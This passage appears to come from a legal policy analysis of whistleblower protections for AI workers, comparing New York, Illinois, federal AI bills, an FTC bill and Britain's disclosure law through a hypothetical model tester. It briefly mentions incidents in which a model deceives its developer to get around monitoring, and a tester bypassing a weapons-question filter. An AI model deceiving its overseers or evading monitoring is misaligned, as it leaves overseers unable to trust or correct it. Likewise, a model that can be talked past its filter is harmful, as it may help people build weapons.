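New York and Illinois apply the standard to every private industry, so their experience should be a good test of this fear. But neither statute requires anyone to count claims, and employees sue in court instead of complaining to a single agency such as OSHA. Measuring the volume of claims would require searching court records and separating the cases about danger from those about violations.

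A simple count of claims before and after the danger standard took effect would be misleading, because both states expanded other protections at the same time. In 2022 New York also began to protect people who report ordinary violations that endanger nobody, and Illinois began to protect internal reports when it began to protect reports of danger. Either of these changes could have brought in many more claims than the danger standard did.

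The wording of the laws gives some indirect evidence. New York's courts were using "substantial and specific" to dismiss cases in 1989, so judges can treat the phrase as a real limit. It may be a weaker limit now that the employee needs only a reasonable belief, since what is reasonable often depends on disputed facts. New York has two other safeguards. Employees must tell the employer first, which lets companies fix some problems before they become lawsuits, and courts can make employees pay the employer's legal fees if a claim had no basis in law or fact.

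Illinois has neither safeguard and accepts a good-faith belief, so a flood of lawsuits should appear there first. There is no clear sign that its lawmakers are alarmed. Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925* (2025), which one lawmaker introduced a few weeks after the amendments took effect, would expressly cover future activities and add compensatory damages. But the bill came too early to reflect much experience with the amendments, and a single sponsor is weak evidence of what other lawmakers think. The flood is still a prediction, and a serious study of Illinois court filings could test it and would be more useful than further argument.

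### The tester in New York, Illinois and elsewhere

In New York, the tester in the hypothetical case has a good claim. The tester does not have to show that the release broke any law, and any federal agency counts as a public body, so it does not matter which federal official received the report. The company would first argue that the tester failed to meet the duty to tell a supervisor. If the tester's manager had seen the result and the company released the model anyway, the tester could answer that the manager already knew and would not act. Arguing that the danger was imminent would be riskier, because nobody can say when an attack might come.

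The tester must still have reasonably believed that the danger was specific, as the WPA also requires. The short gap between the report and the dismissal would help the tester's case, although section 740 has no presumption like California's 90-day rule.

The claim is simpler in Illinois, where the tester could go straight to the agency, would need only an honest belief in the danger, and could defeat the company's defense by showing that the report was one of the company's reasons for the dismissal. Reporting to a senator would be less safe than in New York, because the Illinois Act protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and does not mention Congress.

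In a state without such a law, the tester would have to rely on a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which has a reasonable chance in Washington but would fail in Texas or Georgia. The federal contractor laws might help if the company sells to the government and the tester reported to a recipient those laws cover.

An employee who works remotely may not know which state's law applies. Illinois defines an employer as one with employees in the state, but New York's section 740 does not specify whether it covers someone in Atlanta who works for a company based in New York. If a company fired testers in New York, Chicago and Atlanta for signing the same letter to an agency, the one in Atlanta would probably have no claim under state law.

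## The AI whistleblower bills in Congress

The tester in Atlanta probably has no claim under state law for signing the same letter as colleagues in New York and Chicago. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give all three the same federal claim. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, as S. 1792, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Two House proposals from the summer of 2026 would regulate the companies that build the most capable models. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, includes most of Grassley's text. The FRONTIER Act was developed from that draft but contains no protection for whistleblowers.

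### Almost any employer, if AI is involved

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It defines an "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, with no minimum revenue or computing power. That is broader than the description in The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which refers to people who work for AI companies. The bill could protect a nurse who reports that a hospital's diagnostic software breaks a federal privacy rule, even if the hospital has never trained a model. SB 53's protections, by contrast, apply only to workers at frontier developers.

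The definition of AI is also broad, but it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. That exception could cause disputes because word processors now contain the same kinds of model as chatbots.

The main limit of Grassley's bill is that it covers only people who are paid for their work, so an unpaid adviser to a developer has no protection. The bill protects employees of outside testing firms better than New York's section 740, which covers only the practices of a person's own employer. Under Grassley's bill, a testing firm could not legally fire an evaluator for telling an agency about a danger in the developer's model. But because the developer does not pay the evaluator directly, the evaluator would probably have no claim against the developer for having them taken off the project. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover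 anyone who has access to a developer's unreleased systems under a written agreement.

The bill would forbid retaliation such as dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and blacklisting. It would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which few of the laws discussed so far mention. If a company shut a former employee out of share sales because of a protected disclosure, that person would have a claim under the bill.

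### Security lapses and "AI violations"

An employee could report either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means", even if it breaks no law and does not endanger the public. For example, an engineer could report that hundreds of people were able to copy a company's newest model from an internal server, before anyone had stolen it.

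"AI violation" has two meanings. The first is any violation of a federal law or rule that relates to AI or happens during its development, deployment or use. Besides fraud about a model's test results, this could cover illegal discrimination by a hiring tool, or even unpaid overtime for workers who label the tool's training data. It does not cover breaches of state law, so an employee who reported only that a company had broken its SB 53 framework would have to rely on California law. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI to the definition.

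The second meaning of "violation" matters more to the tester. It is a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The WPA's list does not include national security. The word "violation" is misleading here, because the failure need not be illegal and the bill would not make it illegal.

In both cases, a mistaken employee is still protected if the belief was reasonable. The bill also protects people who start, testify in or assist an investigation by an agency or Congress.

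### The dispute over an appropriate response

The WPA protects a report of a substantial and specific danger, regardless of how anyone has responded to it. Under Grassley's bill, the report must also concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and a research group, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), recommended that Congress delete those words.

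They make three objections. First, the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, a burden that they say no comparable statute imposes. Second, the bill does not define an appropriate response, and the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, so employees and their lawyers would have to guess at its meaning during the years courts took to define it. Third, a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee was not protected.

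The first objection overstates the burden, because the employee does not have to prove that the danger was real or that the response was inadequate. The bill protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and this standard applies to both halves of the definition. Still, the employee needs reasonable grounds for two beliefs instead of one, and the second can be harder to support. A tester who knows what a model did in a test may not know what the security team or the board did with the results.

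Suppose the tester's company responds to the finding by adding a filter that blocks the most obvious questions about weapons, then releases the model. Under the WPA's wording, the filter would matter only because it might make the danger less likely. Under the bill, the company could also argue that it had responded appropriately. If the tester had repeated the test and got past the filter in an afternoon, the tester could easily defend the belief that the response was inadequate. A colleague who had seen only the first result and a memo announcing the filter would have a much weaker case.

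The bill may also fail to protect an employee who reports a danger before the company has had a chance to address it. If an employee finds a danger on Monday, tells a manager that afternoon and is fired on Tuesday, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to address the danger when the employee reported it. The bill expressly protects reports to supervisors, so it was almost certainly not meant to exclude the first report of a danger. The employee could also answer that the company should already have been guarding against the danger. But the bill's wording gives the company an argument it would not have under the WPA.

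The phrase has some merit. Developers openly say that their most capable models could be dangerous, and they test for those dangers because they expect to find some. A law that protected every report that a model "may pose" a danger could cover an employee who only repeated a finding the company had already published and dealt with. Protecting reports about the company's response instead keeps the focus on what the company did wrong. It may also encourage companies to respond well, since doing so would reduce the number of protected complaints.

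Congress could get most of this benefit more simply by following New York's law, which protects reports about an employer's practice. The employee must connect the danger to something the employer does, such as releasing a model with a weak filter, but does not have to judge whether the employer's response was appropriate. Deleting the disputed words, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would be better than keeping them, but replacing them with New York's wording would also address the worry about employees who object to AI in general.

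### Whom an employee could tell

An employee could report outside the company to the US Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not say the agency must be federal, though Gitau and colleagues want it to name state regulators and attorneys general. Inside the company, the employee could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or address the problem.

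The list does not include journalists or outside safety organizations. One of the researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 says the company alleged that they were fired for talking to such groups. If that was the reason, the bill would not have helped them.

A company could argue that the word "regulatory" excludes reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center knows more about testing models than almost any other agency, but it develops voluntary standards and does not regulate anyone. An employee could avoid the problem by sending the same report to a member of Congress.

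The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Because trade secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, a company could argue that an employee acted unlawfully by giving an agency trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law. Extending the immunity to reports of such dangers would remove that argument.

### The Labor Department route and a hidden deadline

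Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure and burdens of proof in AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same rules, and appeals courts applying them disagree about what counts as a contributing factor, so they would probably disagree in AI cases too.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill also has a 180-day kick-out provision with a right to a jury. This may be the most valuable part of the procedure, because Labor Department investigators rarely find merit in Sarbanes-Oxley complaints.

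The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues interpret this to mean that the deadline is the later of the first two dates. Read literally, the bill would bar a lawsuit once either period ended, but then the ten-year limit would never apply, so their interpretation makes better sense of the text.

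None of these limits applies to the complaint to the Labor Department, which has to come first. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint but adopts the aviation law's procedure, which gives employees 90 days. A tester who read about the six-year limit and complained five months after being fired would probably be too late, and the company would argue that a late complaint also rules out a lawsuit. The longer limits would mostly help people who had complained on time and then waited years for a decision. Sarbanes-Oxley gives employees 180 days, and Congress could do the same by adding a sentence to the bill.

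### Double back pay and contracts that cannot waive it

An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs and expert witness fees. The Labor Department or a court could add any other appropriate remedy. A tester who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years would be due $1.2 million in back pay before interest.

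The bill does not mention lost equity, which for an experienced researcher could still be worth more than doubled wages. The bill is meant to restore what a person lost by reporting. It offers no share of any penalty the government collects, so it gives nobody a financial reason to report.

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. The ban on waivers expressly covers agreements that require arbitration, mediation or another private process before the employee seeks relief. A tester dismissed by a company whose standard contract sends every dispute to arbitration could still go to the Labor Department and then to a jury.

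*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as an answer to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, which it says discourage people from going to the government. Under the bill, a company could not use such an agreement to defeat a retaliation claim, but it could still ask employees to sign one, and they may obey it anyway. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include a ban modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

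### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two more members from each party joined them. The draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits.

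Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies Grassley's bill almost word for word on covered people, recipients, procedure, remedies and waivers, including the odd arrangement of the time limits. The important changes are in what an employee may report.

The draft removes "AI security vulnerability" and the disputed phrase about an appropriate response. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under the two paragraphs of the federal code that contain the WPA's main protections. This covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, regardless of how the company responded. It also covers refusals to obey an unlawful order, which Grassley's bill does not mention.

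The Future of Privacy Forum describes the section as protecting reports of violations of federal AI laws, but its summary omits the reference to the Whistleblower Protection Act, the part that would help the tester.

The reference is clumsy, however, because the WPA's paragraphs are about disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. A company could argue that a private tester cannot make a disclosure "under" a paragraph that does not apply to private workers. The better reading is that Congress would be borrowing the WPA's list of what people may report, because otherwise the reference would do almost nothing for the private employees and contractors the section is meant to protect.

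On that literal reading, section 113 would protect a cannery worker who told a federal regulator about contaminated food, because nothing in the borrowed list is about AI and the draft's definition of an employer, like Grassley's, covers almost any business. But the heading refers to "AI whistleblowers", and judges would probably hesitate to find a general whistleblower law in half a sentence of an AI bill. The sponsors should state in the text whether they want to protect only reports about AI or whistleblowing in general.

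The draft would also create new federal duties, and employees could report violations of them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sections on transparency and independent verification would expire after three years. The whistleblower section has no end date, so employees would still be protected after that, but they would have fewer violations to report unless Congress renewed those duties.

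### The FRONTIER Act leaves whistleblowers out

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters instead divided it so that each piece could go to the committee responsible for its subject, as *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan, with the same four colleagues, introduced the main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

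None of the nine sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects whistleblowers. The six sponsors also didn't mention whistleblower protection in the statements collected in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

Nobody seems to have given a public reason for the omission. Hostility to whistleblower protection is unlikely, because Obernolte also cosponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and has spoken of the need to let people report threats without fear. Committee jurisdiction is a more plausible reason. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to the committee that handles labor. A whistleblower section enforced by the Labor Department could likewise have brought in the House labor committee, and the sponsors wanted to move their bill quickly through Energy and Commerce.

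The omission matters more because the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. These include theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, which comments on AI legislation, points out that any employee could use this channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it. The post somewhat overstates the risk, since state laws would protect some of these employees. But an employee in Georgia might have only the promise of confidentiality, which gives little protection when only five people at the company knew about the incident.

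Commerce would also have to review every report from a developer, but only "may" review those from the public. The channel is for incidents. A tester who finds that a model could help with an attack has usually found a capability, which is not yet an incident under the bill's definition.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected if the response was inadequate | Protected through the reference to the WPA | No protection |
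| Weak security around an advanced model | Protected | Protected if it breaks federal law or fits the WPA's list | No protection |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Not mentioned | Protected through the reference to the WPA | No protection |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest | None |
| Arbitration clauses | Cannot waive the employee's rights | Cannot waive the employee's rights | Not mentioned |
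| State AI laws | Not mentioned | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Displaces laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

### What preemption would do to state protections

Section 121 of the draft would preempt (override) some state laws by barring states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. It exempts generally applicable laws, common-law claims, and rules about what happens after a company deploys a model. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive because they apply to every industry, as would common-law claims for wrongful discharge.

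*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and mentions whistleblower protection among the standards that would move to the federal level. The draft's text contains only a ban on enforcing such laws. An employee could argue that SB 53's ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. The company would point to the sponsors' own description, and a court might well agree.

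For three years, a safety researcher in California would then lose SB 53's anonymous internal reporting process, its easier route to a temporary injunction, and its requirement that developers tell covered employees about their rights, none of which the draft includes. The researcher would gain a federal claim with double back pay and no arbitration, and could report to members of Congress, which SB 53 may not protect. If courts accepted the draft's reference to the WPA, the researcher could also report a danger too small to meet SB 53's threshold. If they rejected it, the federal law would remove California's protection for reports of dangers that break no law, without replacing it.

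A California engineer who does not work on safety has less to lose, because SB 53 never protected that engineer's reports of dangers that break no law. The draft might protect those reports for the first time.

In New York, employees would gain protection under the draft and lose almost none. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions to displace, and section 740 would stay in force. An employee there could choose the federal claim and report directly to an agency without first telling a supervisor.

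The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would preempt state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are exempt.

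The June draft limited the preemption to three years, but the bill the sponsors introduced has no such limit. Saxena's September article still describes the preemption as lasting three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the new version would permanently restrict states.

SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt rules on what a developer discloses or reports and who audits it, but not rules against firing an employee. The internal reporting process is less certain to survive. The FRONTIER Act defines disclosure to include giving information about risk practices to any "other person", so a company could argue that the monthly updates count as disclosure.

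The indirect effects would be larger. The FRONTIER Act would replace SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework with a federal duty to publish and comply with one. An accountant in California who reports a breach of a framework is now protected because of the state duty. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so the accountant would be protected as before. The same is true in New York under section 740.

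However, the preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. In the meantime, the accountant might have no enforceable framework to point to. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would solve the problem.

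Employees in California and New York would therefore lose a little under the FRONTIER Act and gain no new right to sue. In states without a general whistleblower law, the Act would create federal violations for employees to report without protecting those who report them. Adding Grassley's text, or the draft's version with a clearer reference to the WPA, would leave employees better off in almost every state.

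### Wide support and no vote

The original sponsors of Grassley's bill were three Republicans (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). In June 2025, the National Whistleblower Center and 21 other groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill. Cassidy chaired the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on the bill himself.

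A year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated on June 5, 2026, showed no action after the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

The proposal was then filed in June 2026 as amendment 6115 to the defense bill. Members often try to attach stalled measures to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. They file many more amendments than come to a vote, so a filing is little indication of what the final law will contain.

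In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5. No published account appears to name an objector or give a reason, so it is unclear whether a senator opposed the policy, wanted changes to the text, or had an unrelated dispute with Grassley.

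Preemption has attracted far more open opposition than whistleblower protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That December, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress to support Grassley's bill and oppose federal preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

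Haworth's description fits the rules on model development better than it fits whistleblowing, since the draft would leave general state whistleblower laws in place. But it points to a political risk. If whistleblower protection advances only in a package with preemption, some of its supporters may vote against the package because they oppose preemption. Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, so employees could use it alongside their state's law, and Congress could pass it without settling the argument over preemption.

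The FRONTIER Act also appears to be still in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on July 23 and no later action as of September. Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original draft could be combined for a floor vote in December. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft.

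Like the contractor bills, these bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, unless the whistleblower text has already become law through the defense bill or another measure.

### The tester under Grassley's bill

If S. 1792 were law, the tester in the hypothetical case would have a federal claim in every state, because the tester found a danger to public safety and the company released the model anyway. The claim would not depend on whether the company was listed on a stock exchange, sold anything to the government or counted as a frontier developer.

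The company would argue that the danger was not specific, as the evaluator's agency could under the WPA. The company could also make two arguments that the WPA does not allow. It could argue that whatever safeguards it had added were an appropriate response and, if the agency that received the report had no regulatory powers, that the tester had told the wrong people.

The company might also try the argument from *Willis* that a routine test report is not a disclosure. That argument would be harder to make than under the federal contractor laws, because Grassley's bill protects "providing information", which is what a tester does, and does not use the word "disclosure" in its list of protected acts.

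The dismissal came six weeks after the report, and that timing would help the tester's case as much as it would under the WPA, but only if the tester filed a complaint with the Labor Department by the deadline.

Grassley's bill would not oblige the agency to act on the report, because it has no equivalent of the Special Counsel's procedure for federal employees. The Institute for Law & AI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The FRONTIER Act would create such an authority. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If Congress passed only that bill, a company in Georgia could probably still fire a tester for giving a warning, even if the warning led the Secretary to suspend the model.

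## Laws and bills that cover every sector

On one reading, the draft Great American AI Act would unintentionally protect a cannery worker. In 2007, some members of Congress tried to pass a single whistleblower law for private employees in every industry. Their bill failed, but a narrower one from October 2026 would cover most of American commerce. Britain has had a general whistleblower law since 1999, and the European Union has required its member states to have one since 2021.

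### The Streamlining bills

In 2007, Representative Lynn Woolsey, a California Democrat who chaired the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections, held a hearing on whether private-sector whistleblowers had enough protection. The witnesses included Jeffrey Wigand, who had exposed wrongdoing in the tobacco industry (U.S. House of Representatives, *Private Sector Whistleblowers*). That November, Woolsey introduced a bill to replace the existing whistleblower statutes. *Time for Congress to Standardize Whistleblower Protections*, an opinion piece in The Hill supporting the bill, called those statutes a "labyrinth."

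The U.S. House of Representatives' *Private Sector Whistleblower Protection Streamlining Act of 2007* (2007) would have protected employees who reported any of three things:

- a violation of federal law, or of state law implementing it, in nine fields ranging from health care to consumer protection
- "a hazard or potential danger" to the health or safety of employees or the public
- fraud in complying with one of those laws or with a professional standard

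The second item would have covered the tester in the hypothetical case. It is easier to satisfy than the WPA because the danger does not have to be substantial or specific. But it would also have covered a complaint about a loose stair carpet, so the fear of trivial claims has some basis.

The bill would have covered almost any business, nonprofit or contractor. Employees could have reported a danger or violation to a manager, a public body, the media or the public, unless the law forbade the disclosure or the information was classified. They could also have discussed a danger with coworkers and outside experts. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 might have had a claim under the bill if what they told outside safety groups concerned a danger or violation and no law barred them from sharing it.

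The bill would have protected reports made "in the ordinary course" of an employee's duties. Five years later, Congress overrode *Willis*, which had denied federal staff that protection. The bill would also have used the WPA's burdens of proof, made arbitration clauses unenforceable, allowed punitive damages and left stronger state laws in place. Employees would have had a year to complain to the Labor Department or go directly to federal court.

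The most aggressive provision would have required the Labor Department to order an employee's temporary reinstatement on request while it investigated, if the complaint set out enough facts to suggest retaliation. A court would have had to do the same before ruling. This would have solved a serious problem, since whistleblowers often wait years for a decision, but companies would have had to take employees back before anyone had properly tested the evidence.

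The 2007 bill never reached a vote. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.6409 in Other Congresses* lists its referral to Woolsey's own subcommittee as the last action. George Miller, who chaired the full committee, cosponsored the bill, so opposition from committee leaders cannot explain its failure. Because there was no vote, there is no list of opponents, and there seems to be no clear public account of who worked against the bill.

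In August 2010, 153 organizations asked House members to cosponsor the legislation, in a letter that New Media Rights published as *Please Support Private Sector Whistleblower Rights* (2010). The letter still used the bill's 2007 number, although the original had lapsed more than a year earlier. H.R. 6409, a bill with the same title, followed in the 2011–2012 Congress, when Republicans controlled the House, and also failed to become law.

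A likely reason is that Congress kept passing narrower laws. It enacted Dodd-Frank two weeks before the 2010 letter and the food safety law a few months after. Each law followed a recent scandal, and each had an agency that wanted the information. A general law would have helped more people, but no particular disaster made it urgent, and every industry would have had a reason to object.

### The bill for companies under the Federal Trade Commission

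The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. It invites tips from the public but cannot protect tipsters from retaliation, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). OSHA cannot take their retaliation complaints either.

On October 9, 2026, Representatives Jan Schakowsky, Lori Trahan and Tom Kean Jr. introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act to close this gap. Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) ties the bill to the release of a film about Frances Haugen, who exposed internal Facebook documents. Schakowsky and Trahan, both Democrats, introduced earlier versions in 2021 and 2024. Support from Kean, a Republican, improves the bill's chances in a divided Congress.

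The bill's reach depends on the FTC's jurisdiction. Section 5 of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) lets the agency act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations" in almost any line of business. It excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers such as telephone companies, and some activities of meatpackers. It also covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, so most nonprofits are exempt. BBB National Programs, which runs certification programs for businesses, adds that the FTC's power over insurance is limited.

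Even with these exceptions, the FTC has jurisdiction over retailers, manufacturers, software firms and all the large commercial AI developers. Some of the excluded industries, including airlines, already have whistleblower laws. The biggest gap is probably nonprofits, which include many hospitals and universities and some of the groups that test AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024* (2024) would have protected reports about violations of any law the FTC enforces, including the general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". That ban applies to new products without Congress having to write rules for them, so it covers AI, which has no detailed code of federal rules. The bill therefore comes close to a general whistleblower statute for commerce.

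Suppose the tester's company advertises that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, and the tester knows this is false. The advertisement may be deceptive even if the company has told investors nothing false. If the company has made no such claim, the tester would have to argue that the release is an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The company would answer that an attacker's victims are not its consumers. The tester would need only a reasonable belief that the report related to a violation, but a report of a plain danger to the public would still qualify for protection less easily under this bill than under the WPA.

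The 2024 version offered strong protections to employees whose reports qualified. They could go straight to a jury under the WPA's burdens of proof, and those who won would receive triple back pay. It covered reports made as part of an employee's job, and it protected contractors and their employees from retaliation by the company they reported. A developer could therefore have been liable for having an outside evaluator removed from a project. Grassley's bill probably would not prevent such a removal.

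It would also have given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for making a protected report, whereas the existing immunity is limited to trade secrets. Companies could not have used confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to keep people from talking to the government, or enforced non-compete agreements against whistleblowers. People whose information led to large penalties would have received awards on the same scale as the SEC's. The 2026 bill's sponsors say it would also provide both protection and financial incentives.

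A law tied to one agency can weaken when that agency's enforcement changes. FedScoop's *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* describes a sharp change in the FTC's enforcement under President Trump, who dismissed its two Democratic commissioners with the Supreme Court's approval. If the FTC brings fewer cases, it will pay fewer awards. It could also take a narrower view of what is unfair, which would make it harder for employees to show that their reports concerned a violation. But under the 2024 text, employees could sue without the FTC's help and could report to Congress or another agency, so their protection would not depend entirely on the commissioners.

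Like the other pending bills, this one will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends. Because it was introduced in October, it is very unlikely to pass in time.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998 after a series of disasters and scandals. The Act did not create a separate law for each industry. It added a few pages to the general employment statute, the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996), and these protect workers whose information tends to show any of the following:

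- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Parliament has since added sexual harassment. Each kind of problem can be past, present or likely to happen, and it can be outside Britain. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows such a problem and, since 2013, that disclosing it is in the public interest. A disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, as disclosing official secrets can be.

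A tester at Google DeepMind in London would therefore not have to show that releasing a dangerous model was illegal, that the danger was "specific", or that more than 50 people might die. On what a worker may report, British law is better for the tester than any US law now in force.

The harder question is whom to tell, because the conditions get stricter as the information travels further:

| Recipient | What the worker must also show |
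|---|---|
| The employer, or a lawyer giving advice | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other body on an official list | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a journalist | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no motive of personal gain; a good reason for going outside; and that the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances |
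| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same, except that no particular reason for going outside is needed |

A good reason can be that the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expects retaliation for doing so. If no prescribed person handles the problem, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy the evidence can also be a good reason.

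This arrangement works less well where there is no suitable regulator. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a government-commissioned study, reports complaints that no prescribed person is specifically responsible for technology. A London tester who took the finding to government AI specialists might therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who took it to a newspaper. The tester would probably meet them, since a mass-casualty attack is exceptionally serious and a government body is a sensible place to report it. But someone deciding whether to speak would prefer not to depend on a tribunal finding the disclosure reasonable.

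Workers bring retaliation claims to an employment tribunal, a specialist court for workplace disputes. *Part V Protection from suffering detriment in employment* (2012) gives them a right not to suffer any "detriment", such as a demotion, because of a protected disclosure. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it. This protection starts on the first day of the job, and compensation is uncapped. The Act also voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so a British employer could not use exit papers like OpenAI's to prevent one.

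### How the British law has worked

Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of the government study, reports that only around 4 percent of whistleblowing claims succeed at tribunals and that claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds.

The 4 percent figure makes the law look worse than it is, because many disputes end before a ruling. Grant Thornton notes that some claimants settle, either through Acas, the public conciliation service, or before the final hearing. Settlements are common in the United States too. GAO's data include 4,773 positive outcomes from OSHA retaliation complaints in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, of which only 203, also about 4 percent, were findings against the employer. The rest were settlements. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the American one leaves out complaints that failed.

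Grant Thornton reviewed 67 publications, interviewed 35 people and held six focus groups. It also tried to use an AI model to extract data from tribunal judgments, but the results were too inaccurate to use. Most of the 14 whistleblowers it interviewed said their employers had victimized them. The main criticisms were these:

- Many workers learn the conditions for protection only after they have spoken.
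- The worker has to prove the link between the disclosure and the retaliation, often against an employer with far more money and better access to the evidence.
- Prescribed persons have no general duty to investigate, and most cannot stop retaliation.
- A tribunal turns a warning about danger into an employment dispute, and nobody may deal with the danger itself.

Grant Thornton warns that its evidence leans toward bad experiences, because people whose employers listened to them rarely appear in such research. It reached no overall verdict. But the last two criticisms would hold whoever was interviewed, because the Act gives workers a claim for compensation, usually after they have lost their jobs, and does not require anyone to act on what they reported.

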